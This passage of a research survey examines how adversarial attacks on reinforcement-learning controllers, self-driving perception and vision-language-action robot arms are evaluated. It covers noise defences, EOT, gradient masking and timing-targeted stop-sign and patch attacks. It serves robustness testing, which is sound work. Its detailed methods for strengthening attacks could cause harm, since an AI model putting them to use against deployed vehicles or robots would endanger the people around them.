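|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −20.8 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| 0.05 | −20.6 | 0.0 | 33.6 |
| 0.10 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 34.0 |
| 0.15 | 14.4 | 20.2 | 26.4 |

Controllers score higher under attack when there is more noise, but this may be because the noise protects them or because it weakens the attack. In Freeway, more noise raises the controller's score under attack from 0 to 20 points. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, doubling σ from 0.05 to 0.10 turns a heavy loss into a comfortable win. The attack allows for the noise, but it used one draw per step at every noise level, and more noise makes each gradient less reliable. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to increase the number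 of draws along with σ and check whether the scores held up.

Sun and colleagues' success and Kumar and colleagues' failure came from experiments that differ in almost every respect, so the first does not refute the second. One controller chooses its action by vote, and the other acts on a single draw. Sun and colleagues gave the attacker a large budget that renewed in every frame, while Kumar and colleagues gave it one budget for the whole episode. Both results are consistent with noise protecting well against small perturbations and poorly against large ones.

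### Why it made no difference for walking robots

For S-PPO, the smoothed controller for continuous actions, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between attacks with and without the noise. They compared four attacks on two simulated walking tasks, and the version with the noise was slightly weaker in six of the eight comparisons. For example, one attack lowered the score in the Walker task to 3,203 without the noise and to 3,225 with it.

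The paper gives no explanation, but the mathematics of averaging suggests one. If the attacker's score is a linear or quadratic function of the observation over the width of the noise, its gradient is at most a linear function. Symmetric noise then cancels out, and

E[∇L(o + δ)] = ∇L(o).

In that case, ordinary PGD already follows the right gradient, and averaging adds only sampling error. This may be a fair approximation for the walking controllers, which take 11 or 17 numbers as input and output motor commands that change gradually. It is much less likely to hold for a Q-network that takes a whole image as input and switches between discrete moves.

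S-DQN's denoiser, which S-PPO lacks, is another possible cause. It was trained only on noisy images, but ordinary PGD takes its gradient at an image without noise, where the denoiser may behave differently. Sun and colleagues could test this by running both attacks on a smoothed Q-network without a denoiser, though their attempt to train such a network failed in all three games.

The effect of including the noise also depends on the attack. PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to train a second program that chooses the direction in which to push the controller. Against S-DQN, it cut the reward by 48.1% in its ordinary form and 55.4% with the noise included, a much smaller gain than for PGD. In Freeway, ordinary PA-AD lowered the score to 19.8, while ordinary PGD lowered it only to 32.0. A tester who had run both would have known that something was wrong with PGD's gradients before anyone designed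 a special attack.

### Attackers who know the transformation

Attacks can also fail because the attacker doesn't know what happens to the observation before the controller uses it. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for controllers in five simulated movement tasks. They tried three kinds of transformation:

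- rounding each reading to the nearest point on a grid
- vector quantisation, which replaces the whole observation with the nearest of up to 500,000 stored ones
- neural-network denoisers, which try to reconstruct the true reading.

Every attacker had the controller's parameters, but only some knew about the transformation. Against attackers who didn't know about it, vector quantisation improved the average score by 55% over an undefended controller, and rounding improved it by 31%. Against attackers who knew about it, the gains fell to 50% and 20%, and the denoisers were about as good as no defence.

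These averages understate how much an attacker gains by knowing the transformation, because they include runs without an attack and runs with random noise. The effect is clearer on the Inverted Pendulum task, where the maximum score is 1,000. Under PA-AD, the undefended controller scored 188. Rounding raised this to 789 when the attacker didn't know about it, but only to 223 when the attacker did. With one of the denoisers, the score fell from 534 to 121 when the attacker knew about it, which is worse than having no defence.

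Vector quantisation was a much more effective defence. Under an informed PA-AD attack in the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot scored 4,103 with the defence and −962 without it. With no attack, the defence lowered the robot's score from 6,859 to 4,785.

It is less clear whether this robustness is real. None of these transformations is random, but rounding and quantisation have no useful gradient, and Luu and colleagues say this is what makes the two strong against informed attackers. Gradient masking works the same way. Three of the five attacks Luu and colleagues used were PGD with only ten steps. PA-AD relies less on gradients because it learns from the controller's rewards, but Sun and colleagues describe it as still using a one-step gradient attack to turn its chosen direction into a perturbation.

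A tester can find harmful inputs without gradients. In the pendulum task the controller has four readings, the grid points are 0.05 apart, and the attacker can move each reading by up to 0.3 either way. Each reading can therefore land on at most 13 grid points, which gives 13⁴ = 28,561 possible inputs. A computer can try all of them at every time step and find the most harmful one. With vector quantisation the controller only receives stored observations, so a tester could list those within the attacker's reach and try each one. If the controller still did well, a problem with the attack's gradients could not be the reason.

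An attack may also fail because of its budget. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that many defended controllers looked robust because attacks with a norm budget can barely change what an image shows. Their attack generates a realistic false image, such as a crossing with the pedestrian removed, and it cut the reward by more than half in various tasks. It is a demanding test, because the attack had real-time access to the true state and full knowledge of the defence. But it shows that even a perfect search within a norm budget can miss serious weaknesses.

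### Noisy gradients

Researchers have studied the effect of noisy gradients most closely in image classifiers. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* starts from a standard result about optimisation. If the objective is smooth and convex and the gradient estimates have standard deviation v, then after N steps the error is of the order of

1/N + v/√N.

Doubling the number of steps halves the error when there is no noise, but with noise the second term soon dominates, and halving it takes four times as many steps. An attacker's objective is rarely convex, so the formula is only a guide, but it suggests that an attack whose gradients vary less should be stronger.

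To test this, the researchers built a classifier that applies random blurs, colour changes, rotations and other operations to several copies of an image and averages the results. They tuned the operations to make the classifier as robust as possible, then attacked it on CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs, and Imagenette, which has larger ones.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Imagenette |
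|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| Standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Improved attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

The improved attack used the same random transformations as EOT but made three changes. Standard EOT computes a loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses. The improved attack instead averaged the network's raw outputs and maximised the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the right one, which made the gradients less variable. It also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. Finally, it combined each new gradient with several running averages of earlier ones, so that random errors partly cancelled. Accuracy on Imagenette fell to 23% with only this last change and to 51% with only the other two. Even with all three, the attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy stopped falling.

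The Imagenette result shows that standard EOT is unreliable as a final test. The attack used the correct distribution and gradients, yet it understated the damage by 64 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, some of the protection seems to have been real. The improved attack gained only 4 points over standard EOT, and the randomised classifier kept 29.9% accuracy where an ordinary one had none. But two deterministic classifiers trained on attacked images did better, keeping 45% and 47%.

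### Does EOT aim at the wrong target?

A more radical criticism is that EOT optimises the wrong thing even when its gradients are accurate. It comes from a dispute about DiffPure, a defence from 2022 that adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification. The idea is that the attacker's perturbation will disappear along with the noise. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, recount how its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell:

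| Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, with AutoAttack | 70.6% |
| Two re-evaluations, one of them using EOT with full gradients | 46.8% and 45.8% |
| Attack and test with the same fixed noise | 16.8% |

Liu and Wei argue that EOT is a transfer attack, meaning an attack built on one model and used on another. EOT looks for a perturbation that works on the average of all noise draws, but the classifier then uses a single draw. This difference matters a great deal with a diffusion model, because in their measurements the model's own noise caused about 170 times as much variance in its output as small changes to the image did.

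They then compared the perturbations directly. For a known draw, PGD can find a perturbation tailored to that draw. The tailored perturbations for two different draws had a mean correlation of only 0.08. The correlation between EOT's perturbation and a tailored one was 0.17, better but still very far from 1. Their accuracy figures for one diffusion defence on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern:

| Attack | Accuracy |
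|---|---|
| None | 86.0% |
| PGD tailored to one draw, tested on another | 77.4% |
| PGD with new noise throughout | 71.9% |
| PGD with EOT | 59.3% |
| PGD tailored to the draw used in the test | 23.7% |

Liu and Wei count only 23.7% as genuine robustness and attribute anything above that to gradient masking. They explain the genuine part by noting that, for a fixed draw, the diffusion model shrinks small differences between images to about a quarter of their size, so less of the perturbation reaches the classifier.

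That last step goes too far. A correlation of 1 is the wrong standard for an attacker who must act before the draw. Write u for the tailored direction, scaled to length 1, which varies from draw to draw. If an attacker commits to a single direction d, its average correlation with u can't exceed the length of the average of u. The square of that length is the average correlation between the tailored directions for two independent draws, which Liu and Wei measured as 0.08. So

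average correlation of d with u ≤ √0.082 ≈ 0.29.

EOT reached a correlation of 0.17, and the highest possible was 0.29, not 1. It could still improve, and Liu and Wei expect that EOT with many more samples might reduce accuracy further. But all the attacks they tested on changing noise had correlations below about 0.2, and an attacker who must choose a perturbation before the noise is drawn cannot reach most of the range between 0.2 and 1.

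The GPS car shows how misleading the comparison can be. The best committed attack always shifts the reading to the right. This agrees with the tailored shift half the time and opposes it the other half, so the average correlation is zero. Yet the committed attack causes a crash in 34.5% of drives, compared with 68.9% for the attacker who knows the receiver's error. Under Liu and Wei's accounting, the difference would count as gradient masking, although the calculation involves no gradients.

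### When a fixed draw is a fair test

A test with fixed noise measures the controller's failure rate when the attacker sees the noise before acting, while EOT measures the failure rate when the attacker must act before the noise is drawn. Which rate matters depends on the order of these events in actual use.

DiffPure's robustness figure fell twice, for different reasons. The first drop, from 70.6% to about 46%, came from better attacks under the same rules, so the original test was weak. The second, to 16.8%, came when the rules changed to let the attacker know the noise in advance. These figures don't show how much of the second drop a better attack could have achieved without that knowledge.

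The fixed-draw test is the right one for a controller if the noise is added before the attacker acts, as when an attacker alters the signal from a noisy sensor. It is also right if the attacker can predict the noise. Programmers often fix the seed of a random-number generator to make their results reproducible. If that seed stays in the finished product, anyone with a copy of the code can work out every draw in advance, and the certificate fails in this case too.

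If the controller draws unpredictable noise after the attacker has acted, the fixed-draw test underestimates its performance but is still useful as a conservative bound. A controller that withstands a thorough search for attacks with known noise doesn't depend on keeping its noise secret, which is valuable when an attacker might learn the noise.

Liu and Wei tested classifiers, and it is unclear how well their numbers apply to controllers. A diffusion policy also generates its output from random noise, but much of that noise may only determine which of several equally good movements the policy chooses. A different draw could then change the action a lot without making it worse. Measuring the correlation between tailored perturbations for a diffusion policy would be a simple extension of their experiment.

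### Many chances to fail

A classifier benchmark usually gives each attacked image one chance, or averages over several. A controller draws new noise at every time step, so the attacker gets many chances. If an attack has probability q of causing a wrong action at each step, the steps are independent, and one wrong action is enough to ruin the task, the probability of failure over n steps is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

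Suppose a controller under attack has an independent probability q of making an error at each step, and one error is enough to fail the episode. It then fails an episode of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A classifier with a 1% error rate under attack would look excellent on a benchmark, but a controller with the same error rate would fail 63% of its 100-step episodes. Even with q = 0.1%, it would fail about 10% of 100-step episodes and 63% of 1,000-step episodes.

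Noise can therefore make a controller more vulnerable under these conditions. If an attack falls slightly short against a controller without noise, the controller makes the right choice at every step. Adding noise gives the attacker a small chance of success at each step, as in the top row of the first table, so the chance of at least one success grows with the number of steps. The AutoAttack results on Imagenette show the effect of the scoring rule. Average accuracy over new draws was 85.5%, but it dropped to 77.3% when the researchers counted an image as wrong after a single misclassification at any point in the attack. They say the best attack for this kind of scoring would be very different from EOT, because the average no longer matters much.

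The independence assumption matters. If the random element is a camera angle that stays the same all day, a 1% chance of an unlucky angle remains 1% however many steps the robot takes. A designer could imitate this by drawing the smoothing noise once per episode, but an attacker who watched the controller's behaviour could then gradually work out the noise and tailor the perturbation to it. Redrawing the noise more often would leave the attacker less time to learn each draw but more chances to exploit an unlucky one.

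A certificate for the whole episode includes this effect, but per-step figures don't. The 63% also holds only if a single error is fatal, and many controllers can recover from one bad action.

### Checks on a failed attack

If an attack fails, the evaluator can start by increasing the number of samples and steps until the controller's score stops falling. When comparing noise levels, the evaluator should increase the number of samples with the variance of the gradients, because otherwise the noisiest controller gets the weakest test.

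Running the same attack with fixed seeds, so that the attacker knows the noise in advance, helps to show whether the noise is protecting the controller. If the attack still fails, the noise is probably not the reason, and either the controller is robust for each draw of the noise or the attack has some other fault. If the attack succeeds with known noise but fails with new noise, the controller depends on the attacker not knowing the draw. That may be acceptable, but the evaluator should report both scores.

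A search without gradients can reveal masking, but it is slow when the controller is random because each perturbation needs many trials. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 12% one takes about 3,800 episodes per perturbation, given the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Finally, the evaluator can compare the score under attack with the score the certificate guarantees. If the two are equal, no attack could lower the score further, and the question is settled. If the score under attack is significantly lower, something is wrong, perhaps the budget or the way the controller adds its noise. Usually the score is well above the guarantee, and the result is ambiguous.

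A task small enough for the best attack to be computed would show whether noise protects the controller or only weakens the test. Kumar and colleagues trained a version of their Cartpole controller that uses only the current observation, four numbers that fully describe the system. They computed certificates for its smoothed form but did not attack it. The best attack on this controller depends only on those four numbers, the remaining budget and the time left, so a computer could find it almost exactly by working backwards from the end of the episode on a fine grid. If the best attack did little more damage than the 128-draw PGD attack, the controller's robustness would come from the noise. If it lowered the score close to the certificate, the PGD attack was too weak, and the high scores of other smoothed controllers would need to be rechecked.

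## Do wrong actions add up to a failed task?

A controller that takes a wrong action gets another observation a moment later, and can correct the mistake if that observation is roughly right. An attack may therefore change many actions without making the task fail. But mistakes can also compound. A robot arm that has drifted off course encounters scenes that its training never covered, so its next action may be even worse.

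The GPS car can illustrate both possibilities. Suppose its controller tries to halve the distance to the middle of the passage at every step. If y_t is the true distance from the middle and the attacker shifts the reading by d_t, then

y_{t+1} = y_t − 0.5(y_t + d_t) = 0.5y_t − 0.5d_t.

Shifting a single position reading by 0.8 metres puts the car 0.4 metres off centre, and correct readings then bring it back to 0.2 and 0.1. If the attacker repeats the shift at every step, the error grows to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 metres but levels off at 0.8, short of the wall at 1 metre, because every false reading still depends on the car's true position. If an attack instead made the controller ignore the car's position and steer it 5 centimetres further off centre at each step, the car would reach the wall in 20 steps.

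### The attacker's own decision problem

To find the worst case, a tester needs the sequence of perturbations that does the most harm over the whole task. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a fixed controller, this is a control problem in its own right. They call their model a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The attacker sees the true state s and chooses a perturbation d within the budget. Because the controller doesn't change, the attacker can treat its reactions as part of the environment, in which d leads to the next state s' with probability

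P(s' | s, d) = Σ_a π(a | s + d) p(s' | s, a).

Let V(s) be the lowest expected return that any attacker can force from state s onwards. It satisfies

V(s) = min_d Σ_a π(a | s + d) Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a)[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')],

where R is the reward for one step and γ is the discount factor. A computer can solve this equation by guessing V, putting the guess into the right-hand side and repeating with the result, since each round brings it closer to the answer. The equation assumes a budget that renews at every step. If one budget covers the whole episode, the state must also include the unspent part.

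The SA-MDP has no separate sensor noise, but adding it is simple if the noise n is new at every step and the attacker acts before the draw. The controller then chooses action a with probability

π̄(a | s + d) = E_n[π(a | s + d + n)],

and π̄ replaces π in both formulas. The average absorbs the noise into the transition probabilities, so the attacker faces the same kind of problem as before. An attacker who sees the draw can minimise separately for each n, and V is then the average of those minima.

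A controller with memory needs more care. A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step, and a robot that plans several movements ahead carries the rest of its plan. Noise from ten steps ago may still affect what such a controller does now. The attacker's state must therefore be the pair (s, h), where h is the controller's memory. If m is the rule that updates the memory, the transition becomes

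P(s', h' | s, h, d) = E_n[1{h' = m(h, s + d + n)} Σ_a π(a | h') p(s' | s, a)].

The same noise draw determines both the new memory and the action, so averaging them separately would give the wrong answer. Noise that persists, such as a camera's tilt, belongs in the state for the same reason. An attacker who can't see the memory or the tilt has to infer them from the controller's behaviour, which is much harder.

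Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. The return lost to the best attacker is at most α times the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause in any state, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. But the return always lies between −100 and 100, so no attacker can reduce it by more than 200. The bound is therefore tighter than this limit only if perturbations change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. It is useful as a training penalty, which is how Zhang and colleagues use it, but it is far too loose to show whether a controller can take some wrong actions and still complete a given task.

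In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic controller is always at least as good as any random one. Zhang and colleagues also prove that this can fail under attack, so randomness in a controller's actions can help against an optimal attacker.

### Attacks that look ahead

Many attacks used in tests don't try to solve the attacker's long-term problem. Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference attack, for example, pushes each action as far as possible from the one the controller would have taken. That can be a poor guide to failure. Suppose the GPS car has some momentum and a controller that overreacts, so that its position follows

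y_{t+1} = −0.5y_{t−1} − 1.5d_t.

Shifting the position reading by 0.4 metres in either direction now moves the car's next position by 0.6 metres. If the attacker always shifts the reading the same way, the car goes 0.6 metres off centre and eventually settles 0.4 metres off. If the attacker instead changes direction every two steps, which disturbs every steering command by the same amount as before, the car swings from 0.6 metres on one side to 0.9 on the other, then hits the wall at the fifth step.

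Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, such as PA-AD, can find such patterns because they learn from whole episodes. However, training takes many episodes and may converge to a mediocre attack.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents an attack that looks one step ahead. The attacker has no access to the controller's network, but it has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and can practise in a matching simulator. From these it learns a substitute controller, a model that predicts the next observation, and a score that separates safe-looking observations from others. At every time step, a 25-step PGD search looks for the perturbation whose predicted next observation scores worst.

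Fan and colleagues tested five simulated tasks with three attack budgets each. In 12 of the 15 conditions, their attack caused more safety violations than every other method with the same access, including random perturbations. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the controller's own estimates of reward and risk. They also ran the attack on a physical mobile robot. A method that looks one step ahead will still miss an attack that has to begin with harmless-looking moves, like the one in Qiaoben and colleagues' grid world.

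### Missed stop signs that made no difference

The best evidence that wrong outputs need not matter comes from driving. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a car fail to stop. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. Then they simulated a car driving towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at the measured rates. The car had a tracker that remembers objects between frames, a route planner and a speed controller.

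The strongest attack hid the sign 71% of the time, averaged over distances, but no attack made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack on the detector YOLO v3 worked well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames, so the car braked in time. The attack's operational envelope, meaning the observation conditions under which it succeeds, did not include the last few metres before the car had to brake.

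Wang and colleagues blame how earlier researchers used EOT. Those attacks sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly, but a car approaching at constant speed records more frames in which the sign is small. The size s is inversely proportional to the distance, so the number of frames near size s is proportional to 1/s². The sign therefore appears at 30 to 60 pixels for twice as long as at 60 to 120 pixels, while uniform sampling gives the larger sizes twice the weight.

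They redesigned the attacks with this 1/s² distribution and limited the sizes to those corresponding to distances at which a missed sign could still affect braking. The average violation rate rose from 0% to about 70%. Correcting the distribution alone gave 20%, and limiting the range alone gave 28%. The original result is therefore due more to poorly targeted attacks than to a car's ability to correct mistakes. Sampling a wider range of sizes would not have fixed this. In a separate simulation, widening the range from 30–100 pixels to 30–416 pixels cut one attack's average success from 70.5% to 51.9%, and the attack almost stopped working between 5 and 20 metres.

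Some of the original attacks caused accidents in other conditions. One made the car cross the line in half of the runs at 35 miles per hour with gentle braking and a tracker that drops a sign after five missed frames, but it never did so with hard braking and the same tracker. A T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from YOLO v3 led to a collision in 0% of runs at 25 miles per hour, 50% at 30 and 80% at 35.

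These figures could be too high or too low because the simulator deleted each detection independently at random. Real detection errors tend to come in runs, because successive frames look almost the same. One of the trackers starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If a detector independently misses 60% of frames, it has a 2.6% chance of detecting the object in all of four given frames and a 4.7% chance of missing it in all of six. Both chances are higher if errors cluster.

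### Tests on a small car and a drone

Nguyen, Lee and Husain cite the stop-sign result as a reason to test on real hardware in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026). They used a small wheeled robot steered along a track by a neural network. Each attack trial had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack. They ran ten trials per attack and ten without one, as well as sham trials that went through the attack procedure without changing anything.

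The average steering deviation was 0.018 with no attack, 0.272 under a one-step gradient attack and 0.419 under PGD. Projecting false lane lines onto the ground produced an average deviation of 0.274. The attacks changed the steering of a moving vehicle, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure lane departures or collisions, and the results can't show how many of the deviations the car would have corrected.

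The PGD result is also hard to interpret, mainly because most of the perturbation was random noise. PGD started from a random point up to 1 unit from the true image in the network's normalised units, or about 57 brightness levels out of 255. It then took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each value by at most 0.1 from that start. Only a trial with pure noise of the same size could show what the optimisation added. The attack also ran on the car's own computer and cut its frame rate by 68.5%, but the slowdown probably explains little of the deviation, because artificial delays that cut the frame rate by 75% produced a deviation of only 0.067.

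The evidence for drones covers a network's position estimates, but not the control loop that uses them. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) studied a network that estimates a person's position from camera images so that a drone can follow them. A second drone would carry a patch that makes the network output a position chosen by the attacker. The researchers optimised the patch's pattern and its place in the image, adding Gaussian noise to the placement and pixels so that the patch would tolerate small errors. Combining gradient steps with random restarts for the placement reduced the attack's error by 42% compared with gradient steps alone.

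Hanfeld and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gain full control of the drone this way, but they scored the patches on still images. In flight, the drone would turn towards the false position, which would move the patch in its view, and the attacking drone would have to follow. An attacker who could not keep up might lose control after the first wrong turn.

### Robot arms under constant attack

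Studies have found that an attack on the camera image can make a robot arm fail most attempts at a task. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested five kinds of imitation-learned controller in simulation, adding one fixed pattern to every camera image throughout an episode. This universal perturbation was optimised for its average effect over states recorded in human demonstrations. A diffusion policy uses random draws to generate its actions, but this did not protect it. Its success rate fell from 97% to 0% at moving a can, from 96% to 1% at fitting a square nut onto a rod, and from 100% to 47% at the easier task of lifting a cube.

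Uniform noise of the same maximum size barely affected the diffusion policy in any of the three tasks, so the pattern caused the failures. But for LSTM-GMM, a controller with memory, noise alone cut success at lifting the cube from 95% to 41%. Kalra and colleagues report that perturbations built for one kind of controller cut another's success on this task by up to 88%. That figure comes from LSTM-GMM, whose success fell to 11%, and random noise can account for nearly two thirds of the drop.

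A visible patch can have a similar effect without covering the whole image. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) optimised a patch on the vision-language-action model OpenVLA and tested it on other models. The patch covered about 5% of the image and was placed so that it would not hide the objects. It reduced the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT, which is derived from OpenVLA, from 98.25% to 5.75%. The success rate of π0, which is less closely related, fell only from 92% to 86%. On a real robot, all nine trials with the patch failed, which supports a failure rate of at least 72% with 95% confidence. But without trials of a random patch on that robot, the result doesn't show that the pattern caused the failures.

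*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees only the beginning of a run. The attacker builds a patch from the first 10 to 40 control steps and leaves it unchanged for the rest of the episode. On a physical robot arm, a printed patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% in one task and from 58% to 8% in another, with 50 trials per condition.

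In simulation, patches built from 30 steps led to failure in 73% to 91% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks. The researchers found the Spatial group hard to disrupt, which they attribute to short, constrained movements that let the robot correct small deviations before the end. In the Long group, deviations accumulated and the robot often ran out of time. But task length can't be the whole explanation. When the attacker saw only ten steps, 83% of episodes failed in the Object group, which has a limit of 280 steps, compared with 71% in the Long group, which has a limit of 520.

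These percentages include episodes that would have failed anyway. Lu and colleagues measured a 46% failure rate for OpenVLA on the Long tasks with no patch. The controller in the 2026 study may have been more reliable, since only 12% of Long episodes failed under one weaker attack. Judging how much an attack contributes to failure requires the same controller's failure rate without an attack.

### The random-patch control

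A fair test also needs an unoptimised patch for comparison. A controller may fail simply because it has never seen a brightly coloured square on the table. If testers compare an optimised patch only with an empty table, they will attribute those failures to the optimisation too.

Liu, Lin and colleagues included this control in *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026). They placed a 25-centimetre square patch on the table beneath an object that the robot had to move. The attack used FastWAM, a controller built around a model of how scenes change. It averaged over ten tasks, states from demonstrations, rotations of the patch, brightness, contrast and the random noise from which FastWAM generates its actions. Each comparison between a clean and a patched image used the same action noise, so any difference came from the patch.

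The attack maximised the change in the network's last internal representation before the action. It did not plan ahead or aim for any particular mistake. One version measured the change by its angle (cosine distance) and another by its overall size. The table gives success rates for the cosine version, each based on 400 simulated episodes.

| Controller | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Extra drop from the optimised pattern |
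|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% | 29.75 points |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 55.5 points |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% | 47.25 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 37.5 points |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% | 50.25 points |

FastWAM's success fell by 63 points, but a random patch alone lowered it by 33.25 points, more than half that drop. The optimised pattern added more damage on each of the other four controllers, even though the attacker had never used them. FastWAM was much more sensitive to any patch. Without the random-patch control, a reader would probably conclude that the attack worked about equally well on the controller it was built for and on LaWAM.

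The control also weakens the evidence that an older attack transfers between models. Liu and colleagues rebuilt TAPDreamer, another published patch method, on FastWAM and tested it on π0. Success fell from 93% to 74.5% with the TAPDreamer patch and to 76.25% with a random patch.

Averages can hide cases where optimising the patch adds nothing. On the Spatial tasks, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of episodes with a random patch, 58% with the version of the attack that measured overall size, and 49% with the cosine version. With 100 episodes per figure, the standard error of each difference is about 7 points, so neither optimised patch had a clearly different effect from the random one.

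The position of the patch mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the cosine patch to the centre of the table, FastWAM succeeded in 78.25% of episodes, more than with a random patch beneath the object. In six tasks with two objects, they moved the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. Only 7 of 300 episodes across the five controllers succeeded, but in 90% of the failures the robot had handled the first object correctly. Errors evidently caused failure when the robot reached the patch, rather than by accumulating from the start. The two-object tasks had no random-patch control, so the concentration of failures at the second object may partly come from having any unfamiliar square beneath it.

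### Why the results differ

The main studies sampled different things and compared their attacks with different controls:

| Study | Random changes in the optimisation | Test runs | Control | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, stop signs | Size of the sign | 10 per attack and speed | Ordinary sign | Printed signs, simulated driving |
| Nguyen and colleagues, small car | None; digital attacks on live frames | 10 per attack | No attack and sham attack | Small robot car |
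| Hanfeld and colleagues, drone | Patch placement and pixel noise | Still images; 10 optimisation runs | Unoptimised patch | None |
| Kalra and colleagues, robot arm | Recorded states only | 150 per controller and task; 60 or 90 for transfer | No attack and uniform noise | None |
| Lu and colleagues, robot arm | Position, skew and rotation | 400 per controller | No patch; random noise for OpenVLA only | 9 trials |
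| Wang and colleagues, robot arm | None | 1,000 per group of tasks | No patch on the real robot | 50 trials per task and condition |
| Liu and colleagues, robot arm | Rotation, brightness, contrast, states and action noise | 400 per controller and condition | No patch and random patch | Printed patches on a real robot |

One likely reason the findings conflict is the software between the neural network and the action. In the driving tests, a tracker combined detections from many frames before the car decided whether to brake. Critics of the first stop-sign attacks had hoped a majority vote would combine detections in a similar way. The robot arms acted far more directly on the attacked network's output, so an attacker who could disturb that output at every step didn't also have to defeat a tracker.

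Whether wrong actions cause the task to fail also depends on when they happen. A stop-sign attack has to work during the few seconds before braking becomes too late, and the original attacks mostly worked earlier than that. A patch beneath an object is in view as the robot reaches for the object, when the robot has the least room for error. The redesigned stop signs and the object-associated patch both succeeded by targeting the part of the task where mistakes are hard to undo.

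The definition of failure also favours the attacker in the robot tests, because a robot arm that hesitates until the time limit has failed. A car can hesitate in front of a stop sign without failing. Either result might change if the researchers swapped their definitions, for instance by counting only dropped objects and collisions as failures for the arm.

The design of a test can change how robust the same controller appears. π0 seemed robust when Lu and colleagues attacked it with a patch built on OpenVLA, still succeeding in 86% of episodes. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the same method on FastWAM and put the patch beneath the object, π0's success fell to 49%. A random patch in that position left success at 76.25%, so the position and the unfamiliar square don't account for the whole difference.

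## How far do results hold when deployment differs from the test?

A failure rate measured under random observations applies to only one distribution of transformations. Testers often use the same distribution to build an attack and to score it, but the controller may encounter a different one in deployment. If any of these distributions differ, the test can understate or overstate the danger.

For the GPS car, changing the noise is enough to change the result a lot. Suppose the attacker still shifts the reading by d = 0.8 metres before the receiver adds its error n, and the car hits a wall if |d + n| > 1, but the receiver is more or less accurate than the tester assumed.

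| Standard deviation of n | Crash rate, noise only | Crash rate, with attack | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 metres | 0.006% | 21.2% | 21 points |
| 0.5 metres | 4.6% | 34.5% | 30 points |
| 1.0 metres | 31.7% | 45.7% | 14 points |

A tester who assumed 0.5 metres would report 34.5%, which is too high for the good receiver and too low for the poor one. But with the poor receiver, the car would crash in 32% of drives even without the attack, so the attack adds less there than in the other two rows.

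In this example the largest permitted shift is the best attack at every noise level, but often the best attack changes with the noise. In the earlier example, stripes were a better attack than the checkerboard when half the images were shifted by a pixel, because the checkerboard's effects cancelled out. If the real camera delivers aligned images 95% of the time, the checkerboard raises the error score by 0.90 on average and the stripes by about 0.60. A tester who assumed an even split would choose the stripes and miss the more harmful pattern. If the tester instead assumed 95% alignment and the real split was even, they would report an increase of 0.90 for a pattern that has no average effect in use.

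### Errors in building and errors in scoring

Let F(d, T) be the failure rate that perturbation d causes under distribution T. Suppose a tester builds d_A to do the most harm under distribution A and scores it under B, but the deployment distribution is D. The reported rate differs from what a fully informed attacker could achieve by

F(d_A, B) − max_d F(d, D) = [F(d_A, B) − F(d_A, D)] + [F(d_A, D) − max_d F(d, D)].

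The bracket containing B is the scoring error, which can be positive or negative. The other bracket is the building error, which is zero or negative because no perturbation can do more harm under D than the most harmful one for D. The two errors can cancel, so a reported rate can be about right even when both assumed distributions are wrong.

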